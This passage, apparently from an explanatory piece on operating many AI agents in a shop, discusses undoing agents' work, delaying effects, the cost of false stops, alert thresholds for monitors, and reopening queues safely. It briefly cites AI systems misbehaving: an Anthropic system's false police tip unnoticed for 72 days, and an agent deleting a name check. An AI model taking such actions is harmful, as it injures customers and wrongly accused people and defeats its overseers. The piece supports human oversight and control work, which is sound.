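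Undoing an agent's work becomes harder as other agents build on it. At Cursor's peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, a fault found after 2.5 hours has about 2,500 later commits on top of it. Removing the fault may break some of those commits, so an engineer would have to retest the remaining code.

The shop can make some effects reversible by delaying them. If a mail server holds agents' outgoing emails for ten minutes, a stop within that time keeps them from going out, and the customer hardly notices the delay. The same method works for refunds and file deletions. It helps only if someone or something raises the alarm before the delay ends, so it would not have stopped Anthropic's false police tip, which went unnoticed for 72 days.

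If the engineer restores the old code while the ticket is still open, another agent can claim the ticket and make the same change again. Closing the whole queue would prevent this, but it would also stop agents from taking the repair tickets. She could put repairs in a separate queue, handled by agents that have not read the original ticket, and have a person approve each refund or email.

### The cost of stopping wrongly

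A false stop wastes work. With the same 500 agents and exponential task lengths, tasks in progress have run for 20 minutes on average. Ending them all would throw away about 167 hours of work, the same amount the agents would do after the queue closes if they were allowed to drain. If each agent saved its progress every 5 minutes, the loss would fall to about 20 hours.

Stopping an agent can also cause damage. If an agent is stopped after updating half of the shop's prices, customers may pay different amounts for the same item. For routine stops, the harness can wait until the agent has completed a full step. If the agent is doing serious harm, half-finished work is usually the smaller problem.

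The evidence needed for a stop depends on how much the stop would cost. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, H the harm that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of stopping for no reason. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a bad change to the checkout form would cost the shop £2,000. Holding one ticket by mistake costs £5, so a hold is worthwhile if the alert has more than about a 0.25% chance of being real. Halting all 500 agents by mistake costs £1,000, so a halt is worthwhile only if that chance is above 33%. In the earlier example, just under 1% of the monitor's alerts were real, which is enough to justify holding the ticket but far too few to justify halting every agent.

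At 1,000 false alerts an hour, however, even cheap holds become expensive in total, and the shop would need a second monitor to release the ones that look harmless. A hold could also cost more than £5 if nobody deals with it promptly.

In August 2026, OpenAI described a rule under which teams that receive a flag should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. The monitoring behind the rule uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model output it covers. Half an hour may be reasonable for a training run in a closed environment, but it is a long time for an agent with access to customers' money. The shop could instead hold a payment ticket as soon as an alert arrives and release it if the alert proves false.

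### Reopening the queue

Restarting can itself cause failures. OpenAI described one on its status page. A circuit breaker, which pauses a system when something looks wrong, had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing power to models. During the pause, other automated systems kept queueing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the pause ended, all these changes ran at once and took several inference engines out of service together. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

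Agents sharing a queue could fail in the same way. When the shop reopens its queue, 500 idle agents could claim 500 tickets within seconds, although they normally start about 25 a minute. They would then all need the test server at about the same time. Releasing 25 tickets a minute would avoid the rush and bring all the agents back to work in 20 minutes.

The tickets also need checking, because some will be out of date. An engineer may have repaired the O'Brien fault by hand while the queue was closed, and an agent that claimed the old ticket might change her repair. For the same reason, agents that paused mid-task should read the current code before they continue.

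If agents were stopped because of their behaviour, the fault may still be there when they restart. OpenAI paused limited internal use of a model for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control before restoring only limited access. The shop could likewise turn the deleted name check into a test, then let a few agents work on a copy of the checkout form before reopening payment tickets to the rest.
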